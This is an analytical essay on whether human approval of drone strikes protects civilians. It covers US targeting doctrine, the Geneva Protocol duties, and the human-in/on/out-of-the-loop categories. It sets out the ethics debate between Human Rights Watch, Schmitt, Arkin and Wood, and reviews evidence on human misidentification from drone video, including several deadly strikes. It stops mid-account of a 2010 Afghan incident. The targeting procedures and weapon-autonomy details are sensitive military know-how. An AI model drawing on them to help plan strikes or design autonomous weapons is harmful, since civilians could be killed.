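# Avoiding civilian deaths as the reason to keep humans in drone targeting

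## How a drone strike is decided and where people take part

A drone strike is an attack by an aircraft with no crew on board. Some drones carry missiles or bombs and fly home afterwards. Others carry an explosive charge and crash into the target, which is why soldiers call them one-way attack drones. By the end of 2025, drones accounted for more than 80 per cent of enemy targets destroyed in the war in Ukraine, according to Ukrainian officials' figures cited in an opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

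Software now does a growing part of the flying, searching and aiming. Governments, armed forces and campaigners disagree about how much of the decision to strike must stay with a person. A common argument for requiring a person's approval is that it protects civilians, because people can tell civilians from fighters and machines cannot yet do so reliably. Testing this argument requires knowing what people actually do in a strike. Usually, several people make parts of the decision, over minutes or weeks, and software already makes others.

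### The legal duties

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on protecting civilians from attack. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, although it accepts the core duties as law.

The rule of distinction, in Articles 48, 51(2) and 52, requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An attack can therefore be lawful even if the attacker expects it to kill civilians, so civilian deaths alone do not prove that anyone mistook the victims for fighters.

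Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions, which are feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit the harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

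Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilians, such as homes, schools and places of worship. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply the rule about persons only where substantial doubt remained after it had assessed the available information.

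### One strike, step by step

Strikes by large, remotely piloted aircraft such as the American MQ-9 Reaper go through the fullest version of the process. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, the basic crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a second crew member, who operates the sensors and weapons. A mission coordinator joins them when required. A unit with several aircraft and crews can keep watch for 24 hours. Image analysts at other sites study the same video, and a commander oversees the crew with support from intelligence staff and a lawyer.

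US targeting doctrine divides the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The last public edition is by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018). The Pentagon revised the doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026 without releasing the text, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, so some details may have changed. If planners chose the target days earlier, the crew uses the six steps to confirm that the planners' reasons still hold. If the target turns up during the mission, all the work, including choosing the target, has to happen within those steps.

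Suppose a lorry stops at night beside a farmhouse and several men unload long crates. A sensor operator or an image analyst notices them on the infrared video. At this stage the doctrine calls the lorry only an emerging target, meaning a sighting that merits evaluation. The staff can discard it, put the place on the no-strike list, keep looking, pass it to the slower planning process or continue with the current process.

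Software already does much of the work of finding targets. Machine vision, which finds and labels objects in camera images, can search far more video than any team of analysts. Ukraine's Avengers platform can flag up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, or about one every 50 seconds, and people then validate the targets, The Cipher Brief reports. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which has a digital map display, in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

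In the fix step, the crew focuses its sensors on the lorry to confirm what it is and exactly where it is, and to estimate how long it will stay within reach. This step should produce positive identification. Italy's reservation to NATO's (2016) targeting doctrine places positive identification in the fix step whenever a target arises during a mission.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define positive identification by its methods: visual recognition, electronic signals, friend-or-foe transponders and other physical measurements. These methods can show that an object is a particular model of tank. In rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire, the term has a stricter meaning, which is reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a lawful target. Knowing the model of a tank in an enemy column is nearly enough to meet that standard. When men are unloading crates at a farmhouse, physical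 identification does very little to show whether they are lawful targets, so analysts also need to know what is in the crates and who the men are.

When the lorry drives away, the sensor operator tracks it, often with software that keeps the camera on a moving object. The identification is only as reliable as the track that connects it to the object now on the screen. If the lorry passes under trees and the crew loses it, the next lorry to come out may be a different one. Under the doctrine, the crew should then repeat the fix, and perhaps the search as well.

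The decision is made in the step called "target" in the doctrine. Operations staff check the lorry against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. Specialists choose a weapon and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian objects nearby. A lawyer advises, and Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders. A commander gives the approval, and that commander's rank varies a great deal with the strike. Under the doctrine, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President if the expected harm to civilians passes a set threshold. For a fleeting target, authority should preferably go to the headquarters with the best view of events.

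The crew then attacks, but only after its members have received and understood the order. They keep checking what they see until the weapon lands, in case a family walks out of the farmhouse. How late they can call off the strike depends on the weapon. A laser-guided missile follows a spot of light that the sensor operator holds on the target, so the crew can still divert it in flight by moving the spot to empty ground. They cannot divert a bomb that steers itself to satellite coordinates once they have released it.

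After a strike, the crew uses the same camera to confirm the hit and make a first estimate of the damage. Analysts later study the wider results, including harm to civilians. Under the doctrine, staff generally do not recommend a second attack based on the first assessment unless a miss is confirmed.

Even for large aircraft, this process can be shorter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that when the aircraft that spots a target also carries weapons, finding and fixing the target may happen almost at once, and coordination and approval may take much less time. The system allows a long watch by a full team when there is time, but not every strike includes one.

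### The same steps with a small drone

A small one-way attack drone can cost as little as $400, and in 2025 Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion to buy millions of them, according to The Cipher Brief. Typically, one pilot flies the drone using a camera on its nose, and the flight lasts only minutes. Often another drone or a command post has already found the target. The pilot then does most of the tasks that the Reaper's team divides among its members: recognising the object, following it, judging who is near it and steering the drone in. The commander's approval may be an order, given before launch, to attack any enemy vehicles that appear on a certain road, and no lawyer watches the video.

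The legal duties are the same whatever the drone's price, but Article 57 requires what is feasible, and a lone pilot with a few minutes of battery can do much less than a team with a day to work. A Reaper crew in doubt can circle and wait, while the pilot of a one-way drone can look a little longer, choose another target or discard the drone.

Losing the radio link also has different consequences for a Reaper and a small drone. A Reaper flies itself to a preprogrammed area until the crew regains control (Bentley, 2022, *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*). A small drone may crash when jammed, often near the end of its flight, when it is low and close to the enemy. Engineers have responded with last-mile autonomy, in which software steers the drone through the final part of its flight to a target that a person has chosen. Once the link is gone, that person cannot call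 off the attack. The drone destroys its own camera on impact, so somebody needs a second drone to see what it hit.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI classify these arrangements by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves that strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon can strike by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, after launch nobody approves the individual strike or can stop it. Outlook India points out that these are working terms, not agreed legal classes.

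An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which includes weapons supervised by an operator who can override them, so a weapon with a human on the loop counts as autonomous. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view, shared by the US government, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and object that it is broad enough to include missile interceptors and even landmines. The definition also does not require modern AI. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could find enemy radars by their emissions and destroy them.

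The Department calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, which roughly matches having a human in the loop. The software may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target. The operator only has to select the targets. So having a human in the loop does not show that a human recognised the target. The operator may have studied the video closely or accepted a box that the software drew around a vehicle.

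A single system can carry different labels, partly because its software may act alone at one step and wait for a person at the next, and partly because its owner can change the settings. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The same drone becomes an autonomous weapon if its owner removes that step, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether the owner has done so. A 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked autonomously in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes that description.

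Interceptors vary in the same way. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Octopus destroys incoming drones without a person approving each shot. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that with another generation of interceptors, an operator selects the target and gives the command, and then the drone does the rest. Both are used against drones with nobody aboard, so a wrong choice of target is much less likely to kill a civilian than in an attack on a vehicle or a house.

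The hardest cases depend on what counts as the target. An operator may select a group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the software then searches for them one by one, it is unclear whether a person or the software has selected those tanks.

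The same difficulty arose on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Outlook India's summary, an investigation by *The New York Times* found that people had directed the drone to the station and that software on board had then apparently picked the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. The finding rests on recovered wreckage and on Ukrainian officers and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed it. The drone was an autonomous weapon if the target was the tanks, but it had last-mile autonomy if the target was the station, which a person chose. In either case, people had picked a petrol station in a city before the software chose anything.

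## The argument that civilian protection requires a human

The case for keeping a human in the loop to protect civilians has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers must keep civilian deaths low.
2. To keep them low, attackers must tell civilians from targets.
3. People do this better than machines.
4. A person in the loop will use this ability before approving a strike.
5. Therefore, a person must approve every strike.

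The duty to keep civilian deaths low is a moral and legal commitment, so no measurement could refute it. Evidence is relevant only to how low deaths can realistically be kept, which depends on whether the alternative is another weapon, soldiers on foot or no attack at all.

Records of past strikes can show how much keeping civilian deaths low depends on telling civilians from targets. Attackers kill some civilians because they mistake them for fighters, and others because they are near an intended target. In Afghanistan, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties from US operations, according to Larry Lewis's 2018 report for the American research organisation CNA. Perfect identification of targets alone would not have prevented the other half.

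To compare people with machines, a tester has to give both the same images and the same time to look, then count the civilians each would have attacked and the fighters each would have let go. Counting only the civilians would favour software that never fires.

A high score in such a test does not prove that a person will use the skill in a real strike. The useful evidence is about behaviour. For example, an experimenter can add wrong targets to the software's suggestions and count how many of them the reviewers reject under time pressure.

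Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing else protects civilians as well as a person's approval just before the strike. A commander could instead send the weapon only where there are no civilians, or restrict it to objects that no civilian uses, such as missiles. Lewis argues that human judgement protects civilians better when armed forces apply it throughout the planning of an attack than when they rely on the final decision to fire.

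### Never, or not yet

The claim that people are better than machines at telling civilians from fighters can mean that machines will never do it well enough, in which case a human will always be needed. It can also mean only that machines cannot do it well enough yet, in which case a human is needed until they can.

*Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, is an influential statement of the permanent version. It concludes that fully autonomous weapons "inherently lack" the human qualities needed to obey the law of war, most importantly the ability to understand intentions. In many recent wars fighters have worn no uniform and only their conduct has set them apart from civilians, so a soldier has to judge what a person is trying to do.

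Human Rights Watch imagines a frightened mother running after her two children and yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, while a machine might register one person running towards it and two more with guns. Human Rights Watch quotes Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, as saying that "humans understand one another in a way that machines cannot."

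The example is less convincing for drones than for soldiers on the ground. The soldier is close enough to hear the mother and see her face, but a drone operator usually watches silent video from above. People need cues like these to apply their understanding of one another, and the operator misses many of them.

A machine's lack of feelings does not settle what it can recognise either. Human Rights Watch relies on the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who wrote that a system without emotion could not predict others' emotions or actions "based on its own states". This rules out one method, putting oneself in the other person's place. Software might still learn from thousands of examples how children at play move and how frightened people run. Whether it can learn this well enough has to be tested. Human Rights Watch asserts that no technical fix could close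 the gap between machines and humans, but its argument from emotion does not prove that.

The permanent version of the argument is stronger on proportionality. Suppose an autonomous aircraft correctly finds an enemy leader in a city, where cars come and go and a school bus may appear. The aircraft would have to weigh the value of killing this leader, which can change from day to day, against the civilians likely to die. An investigator can often establish afterwards whether a dead man was a civilian, but cannot establish in the same way how many civilian deaths the leader's death was worth. Without a correct answer to compare either a machine's or a person's decision against, it is hard to say what it would mean for machines to do this "as well as" people.

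Some people who doubt machines hold both versions of the argument. Human Rights Watch also argues that autonomous weapons might lack adequate sensors, an objection that better sensors would resolve. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) reports that Sharkey doubted in 2011 that artificial intelligence would reach human-like abilities within fifteen years, or by 2026. His doubt belongs to the provisional version because it covers only a fixed period.

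The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, also suggested in 2011 that an autonomous system might be programmed to act "far more cautiously on the battlefield than a human being", according to Schmitt and Thurnher. In a 2017 statement to treaty negotiators, which CNA quotes, the ICRC said that for attacks to be lawful, human control should include supervision, the ability to intervene, predictability, and limits on the weapon's tasks, targets, surroundings, running time and movement. People can set most of these limits before launch.

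### Anthropic's statement

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prominently made the provisional version of this argument in February 2026. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted its AI contractors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defined as those that take humans out of the loop entirely.

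Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He argued that supplying the systems anyway would put American troops and civilians at risk. Without proper oversight, he wrote, the weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day, and the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

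In a later statement reported by TechCentral.ie, Amodei gave reliability as the reason for the refusal on weapons and fundamental rights as the reason for the refusal on surveillance. More reliable models would therefore remove the objection to weapons but not the one to surveillance.

Amodei's claim is about frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude. It does not settle whether narrower software can recognise a tank in an infrared image. He also assumed that troops have good judgement, and did not say how reliable AI would have to be for Anthropic to change its mind.

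The Pentagon's public reply did not address reliability either. Emil Michael, the under-secretary of war, called Amodei a liar who wanted personal control of the US military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). His complaint is about who should decide, and it could be entirely justified even if the models were too unreliable for the job.

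### What "not yet" gives away

The provisional version implies that protecting civilians does not require human approval for strikes where no civilians are present. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013) gives the examples of an attack on a tank formation in a remote desert and an attack by warships far from shipping routes. Lewis adds underwater warfare and air defence, where civilians are rare or easy to identify. He suggests that states could begin with these easier settings, learn from the results and only then consider harder ones.

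This exception applies only if somebody establishes that the area is empty of civilians and it stays empty while the weapon searches it. Schmitt therefore requires that people be able to confine such a weapon to an area, through its range or programming, and notes that time limits can serve the same purpose. An area without civilians may still contain friendly troops, or enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The law protects those enemy soldiers too, but a rule designed only to save civilians gives no reason to check for them.

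The provisional version also loses its main reason for human approval once machines identify targets as well as people do. Approval might still be useful, because a person and a machine that make different mistakes can catch some of each other's. But its defenders would have to show that human review improves the machine's decisions enough to justify the delay and the lawful targets wrongly rejected.

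### The replies to Human Rights Watch

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than people do. He proposes an "ethical governor", software that checks every attack before the weapon may fire. As Human Rights Watch describes it, the governor first applies a series of yes-or-no tests. It blocks any attack that would break the law or the rules of engagement, or that the weapon's orders do not require. If the attack passes, the governor estimates the chance of military success and the likely harm to civilians, and permits the attack only if it minimises that harm in relation to the target's military necessity.

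However, the governor cannot itself tell civilians from fighters, which is the skill in dispute. It can block an attack on a civilian only if the sensors and recognition software identify the person as a civilian. If they label a farmer as a fighter, the governor will apply the rules for fighters to him. Arkin himself accepts that it is too early to say whether effective compliance is feasible.

Arkin also argues that a machine feels no fear or anger and has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. This is a real advantage over an infantryman at a checkpoint. It is a smaller one over a Reaper crew, who are too far from the target to be in danger from it, although they may still fear for friendly troops on the ground.

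Human Rights Watch accepts that emotions can lead to attacks on civilians but argues that compassion also restrains people from killing. Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, answers that unchecked emotions drove atrocities in Rwanda and the Balkans. Examples on both sides show that emotion can either endanger or protect civilians, but not which effect is larger in a drone crew.

Schmitt's main objection is that Human Rights Watch confuses unlawful weapons with the unlawful use of lawful ones. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy soldiers. A rifle is lawful, though shooting a civilian with it is a crime. A critic who wanted to class autonomous weapons with biological weapons for being indiscriminate would have to show that no army could ever aim them properly in the circumstances for which it intended them. Schmitt's example is the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq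 unlawfully fired at cities in the Gulf War of 1990–91 but could lawfully have fired at troops in open desert.

This is a good reply to a total ban, but a much weaker defence of sending an autonomous drone over a town. Schmitt himself accepts that an army may not use a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters where both are present. A weapon designed to attack people in cities would itself be unlawful if it lacked that ability. Human Rights Watch takes its examples from places where civilians and fighters are mixed together. For those places, the two sides largely agree that a weapon must be able to tell them apart, but disagree about whether a machine can.

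Schmitt thinks software could estimate the probability that someone is a fighter, lowering it if the sensors detect a child and raising it if the person fires a weapon. People would set the level of doubt at which the system must hold its fire. Schmitt admits that measuring doubt precisely, and adjusting for the situation, would be "highly challenging". His account was a forecast, since he was writing in 2013 about weapons that he believed were still at the design stage.

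On proportionality, he notes that armed forces already rely on algorithms to estimate collateral damage, and that an autonomous weapon could run similar ones. Judging military advantage is harder, and he did not expect machines to do it well in the near future. He proposes that people make much of the judgement in advance. A commander could set a very cautious limit on the civilian harm acceptable for destroying one tank, and let the software raise it if the tank was part of a large concentration of forces.

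Schmitt and Thurnher also insist that the law may not demand more of autonomous weapons than of weapons that people operate. Enemies have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, and nobody concludes that human-operated weapons are unlawful because the disguise sometimes works. People also make mistakes when their equipment is right. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Schmitt concludes that having a person in the loop is "not a panacea". The case shows that human approval does not guarantee safety, but a single disaster cannot show whether people or machines err more often.

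A reply in Lawfare went further, arguing that a pre-emptive ban could erode distinction and proportionality. That would be a serious harm if autonomous weapons proved better at distinguishing civilians from combatants, which again depends on their performance.

### Wood's bomb and drone

In the most recent of these replies, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the military ethicist Nathan Wood (2026) points out that the law makes distinction a duty of attackers. Nobody expects a grenade to recognise civilians, because the person who throws it has to know what it will do and choose the place accordingly. Wood thinks the same is true of an autonomous weapon.

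Wood divides wars by how easily attackers can recognise the fighters. Where armies wear uniforms and the aim is to destroy equipment, attackers can tell targets from civilians mostly by recognising objects, which machines can do. Where fighters look like everyone else, he concedes that machines will be practically unable to pick them out when no fighting is going on, but adds that people cannot do it either. Both must usually wait until someone takes part in the fighting. Some ways of taking part are hard to see, such as acting as a lookout or directing mortar fire by telephone. A cautiously programmed weapon would treat everyone doing these things as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence, and so would miss many fighters in order to spare civilians.

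Wood then describes an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians, including cleaners and secretaries, work inside, and an office building stands next door. He stipulates that destroying the centre is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside, or send in a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone recognises uniforms well but weapons less well, and will probably mistake some mops for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols. Wood expects it to kill three to five civilians.

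Wood concludes that Article 57 obliges the attacker to use the drone. An obvious objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect, while the drone picks him out and shoots him. Wood replies that the drone is a tool that carries out a process. In his view, the only attack is the one a person directed at the command centre, and the civilian deaths are incidental to it, whichever weapon causes them.

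That reply depends on treating the whole building as the target. If each person the drone shoots is a separate target, the attacker has sent a weapon knowing it will aim at several civilians. Wood acknowledges in his notes that a core part of his legal argument is controversial.

The example also omits the alternative that matters most for human control, the same drone with a person approving each shot. If the radio link worked inside the building and the operator could tell a mop from a rifle, more civilians might survive. Article 57 would then favour human approval for the same reason it favours the drone over the bomb. Wood has shown that an autonomous weapon can be better than a bomb, but not that it is better without a person approving its shots. That depends on what the person would see and do.

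### Does the law demand a human or a result?

The articles of Additional Protocol I described earlier do not require a person to approve each strike, and they do not specify how long before the explosion the attacker must decide. Armed forces have long used missiles that fly to a chosen target by themselves.

Under the treaty, proportionality depends on the civilian harm an attacker reasonably expects, not simply on the result. Schmitt gives the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and causes fifteen. If five deaths would not have been excessive, the attacker has not broken the proportionality rule. Wood cites a related principle from a war crimes case after the Second World War, that courts should judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. A careful attack that turns out terribly can therefore still be lawful, and a reckless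 attack does not become lawful because it happened to kill few civilians.

The law requires people to make a reasonable judgement about what an attack can be expected to do. The authoritative ICRC commentary calls proportionality a matter of "common sense and good faith" for commanders. Human Rights Watch cites this passage to show that a machine cannot make the judgement, while Schmitt cites it to show that the law allows a wide margin and does not expect perfection. The passage supports both points, but it does not settle whether a commander who judges before launch must judge again just before the strike.

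Whether a judgement made at launch is enough depends on how well the commander can foresee what the weapon will encounter. That judgement can cover everything likely to happen if the weapon will search one empty valley for ten minutes, but if it will search a town for a day, the commander cannot know who will be standing beside the target when the software finds it. The duty to call off a mistaken strike also continues after launch. When nobody is watching, only the software can detect the mistake, so it must be able to detect the sort of change that would make a person stop. This continuing duty is the strongest legal reason for keeping someone involved until late in the attack, though it applies only as far as such involvement is feasible.

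Neither side would accept nominal supervision. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the person supervising it has too limited a role to make a difference. It quotes Thurnher, a supporter of autonomous weapons, who wrote that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Both sides therefore assume that the person will use their ability to recognise civilians.

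Lewis would judge autonomous weapons by what happens to civilians. He argues that treaty negotiators have focused too much on human control, which is a process, and too little on mistaken attacks, the outcome they want to prevent. He proposes comparing the rates of such attacks with autonomous and other weapons. He suggests that if autonomous weapons had the lower rate, using them might count as a "feasible precaution" under Article 57. States could then have a legal duty to prefer them.

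The suggestion is sound if the rates being compared come from similar missions in similar places. An autonomous weapon that targets tanks in the desert will kill fewer civilians than soldiers in a city, even if it is much worse than they are at identifying targets. Lewis also warns against inferring safety from good equipment. In Afghanistan, US drones had excellent cameras and precise weapons, yet their record on civilian harm was worse than that of crewed aircraft.

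Article 57 can also require an attacker to get a person's approval for a strike, if that approval is feasible and lowers the expected harm to civilians. If the delay or the person's mistakes raise the expected harm, the same article counts against requiring approval. The law therefore has no fixed preference for people or machines, and settling the dispute requires knowing which arrangement harms fewer civilians in a given kind of strike.

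### What would remain if the machine were perfect

If a weapon never mistook a civilian for a fighter, protecting civilians would be almost no reason to have a person check its identifications, but two other arguments for human control would remain.

One argument is about accountability. Human Rights Watch asks whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot would answer for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. It argues that holding any of the first three liable would be difficult and perhaps unfair, and that a robot cannot be punished. A later report, summarised in Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019), examines the obstacles under criminal and civil law. Schmitt replies that people remain responsible if they launch a weapon into a situation where excessive civilian harm is likely.

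Perfect recognition would prevent some of these cases, because the weapon would no longer kill civilians by mistake. But it could still carry out an unlawful order. It could also kill civilians it had correctly identified, if someone had judged their deaths acceptable in order to hit the target. The victims' families could still reasonably ask who made that judgement, and even a very low error rate would not show who did.

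The other argument is about dignity. In 2013 Human Rights Watch called on states to accept that only a person should decide to use lethal force against another person. This demand does not depend on how often machines make mistakes, and it covers soldiers as well as civilians. Many people seem to share the feeling behind it. In a survey that Arkin helped to conduct, more than half of the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a life, although he cautioned that the sample supported only descriptive conclusions. Someone who holds this view will object to a machine killing an enemy soldier in an empty desert, even though the argument from civilian protection gives no reason to oppose that strike.

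## How well people identify targets from drone video

Anyone who claims that people identify targets better than machines needs a measure of how well people do it. Drone crews have to work from video, and the video itself is part of the difficulty.

### What the viewer can see

In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army scientist, measured how much detail people need to interpret an image. He showed observers models of military vehicles and a soldier through night-vision equipment, and found the finest dark and light stripes they could make out under the same conditions. His results, the Johnson criteria, give the number of stripe pairs that must fit across the narrowest part of a target for observers to succeed half the time. A digital camera needs at least two pixels for each pair, so the criteria convert roughly into pixels. The last column of the table applies them to a person 50 centimetres wide.

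| Task | Stripe pairs across the target | Pixels across the target | Ground covered by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: something is there | 1 | 2 | 25 cm |
| Recognition: it is a person, not an animal | 4 | 8 | 6 cm |
| Identification: it is a particular type, such as a soldier in a certain uniform | 6.4 | 13 | 4 cm |

A viewer may also need to tell whether the person is carrying a rifle or a spade. Either is about a metre long but only about 5 centimetres across. Fitting eight pixels across that width requires each pixel to cover about 6 millimetres, which is 40 times finer than the detail needed to detect the person. The true gap is probably smaller, because an object's length also helps people recognise it. These figures are for viewers succeeding half the time, and near-certainty takes about twice the detail.

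When an operator zooms in, the video shows more detail but less of the surroundings. A picture 1,920 pixels wide covers 480 metres of ground when each pixel covers 25 centimetres, but only about 12 metres when each covers 6 millimetres. An operator who zooms in far enough to see what a man is holding may no longer see children across the road.

*Above the law* (Krebs, 2023), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, reconstructs two Israeli attacks in Gaza in which these limits mattered. In January 2009, five men from the Al-Samouni family stepped out of a house to collect firewood. According to the Israeli military's investigation, the drone images were so grainy that the people watching mistook the long objects in the men's hands for rocket-propelled grenades. The first projectile killed two of the men. More projectiles then hit the house and killed 19 of their relatives.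 About 100 people were sheltering inside, where the camera could not see them. Israeli soldiers had sent them there the day before, so the army had information about the house that the drone images could not show.

In July 2014, drone operators watching a Hamas compound by Gaza's harbour mistook several running figures for fighters. Missiles killed four boys aged 10 and 11 and injured four other children. The operators had seen only three or four figures, and Krebs suggests that they had zoomed in too closely to notice the rest. The victims are easily recognisable as children in photographs that journalists nearby took from the ground, but a military expert who reviewed the drone video for the Israeli state found it very difficult to tell that they were not adults. A standing person appears shorter when filmed from steeply above, which hides much of the height difference between a boy and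 a man.

Infrared cameras detect warm bodies at night but do not show colour. In October 2015 an American AC-130, a crewed gunship, attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. The crew could see the building on infrared, but not the colours of the organisation's flag.

A satellite link also delays the picture, commonly by a second or two, which is long enough for someone to walk through a doorway. Viewers also tire during long shifts. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a dial and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice its usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Relief crews reduce this problem for large drones, and small one-way drones usually don't fly long enough for it to arise.

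### What the viewer expects to see

When a picture is too coarse to show what an object is, viewers rely on what they already believe. This makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to read unclear evidence as support for it.

Prior information can help people interpret an image. A doctor, for example, should read a faint shadow on an X-ray differently if the patient has smoked for forty years. But it is a mistake to count the same information twice. Suppose an intelligence report leads a drone crew to watch a certain car, and the crew then decides, because of the report, that a bag in the car is a bomb. The bag now seems to confirm the report, although the crew would not have suspected it in any other car.

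Expectation can even override a correct first impression. According to CNA, two American pilots near Basra, Iraq, saw something orange on a convoy in March 2003 and wondered whether it was the panels that mark friendly vehicles. Their controller wrongly told them that no friendly forces were near. They then decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find, and attacked what was a British unit, killing one soldier and wounding four.

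Something similar happened at Kunduz. The gunship's sensors first pointed at an empty field, so the crew looked for a large building nearby and found the hospital. The navigator questioned the choice. A colleague pointed the sensors at the original coordinates again and found the correct building. The crew now had two candidates, so they asked for a better description and were told that the target had an arch-shaped gate. They looked at the hospital, found a gate with a covered overhang, and agreed after some discussion that it matched. Krebs points out that they did not then look for a building that matched better.

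Live video can also draw attention away from better evidence. Krebs cites an experiment by John McGuirl, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who had people manage a simulated emergency using aerial pictures together with spoken and written messages. The participants trusted the pictures more than the messages, and nearly all of them missed important changes that appeared only in the messages. Drone crews also have to combine video with radio calls and typed messages, though the experiment did not involve choosing targets.

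### How often people get it wrong

The best-known figure on misidentification comes from Lewis's paper for CNA, which attributes about half of US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to it. The paper draws on his earlier studies of American operations and illustrates the finding with three incidents. In one, soldiers in Kunar province in 2011, who had been attacked every day of the previous week, saw four people moving on a ridge near a position from which they had been attacked before. Nobody was wearing a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the shoulder. They were girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The attack killed one and wounded four.

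That incident did not involve a drone, and neither did another in which a sniper shot a farmer holding something that looked like a weapon. The figure covers all US forces, so it cannot show how well drone crews identify targets. Lewis also includes several kinds of mistake in it: misreading how someone looks or behaves, connecting intelligence with the wrong person, and losing track of what is happening. A sharper camera would mainly help with the first.

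The figure also doesn't measure how often troops mistake civilians for fighters. Lewis doesn't give the number or dates of the incidents behind it, or count the occasions when troops correctly recognised civilians and held their fire. Misidentification could cause half of the casualties whether troops made the mistake once in ten decisions or once in ten thousand. The true share may also be higher than the recorded one, because a dead civilian may stay in the records as a fighter if nobody reports who he was.

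Lewis also reports that US drones in Afghanistan had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents that crewed aircraft had. He blames a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information, not the cameras, and limits the result to the period and setting he studied. People also misidentify their own side, even though friendly forces try to make themselves recognisable. Of the 109 American casualties in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003, 19 were from friendly fire.

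### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

A US Special Forces team landed before dawn in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, with Afghan soldiers and police, to carry out a search. An AC-130 gunship and a Predator, an armed drone older than the Reaper, watched over them. While the team waited for daylight, it received intelligence that enemy forces were going to attack. The Predator's crew, at a base in Nevada, saw two large cars driving towards the team and assumed the attackers were inside.

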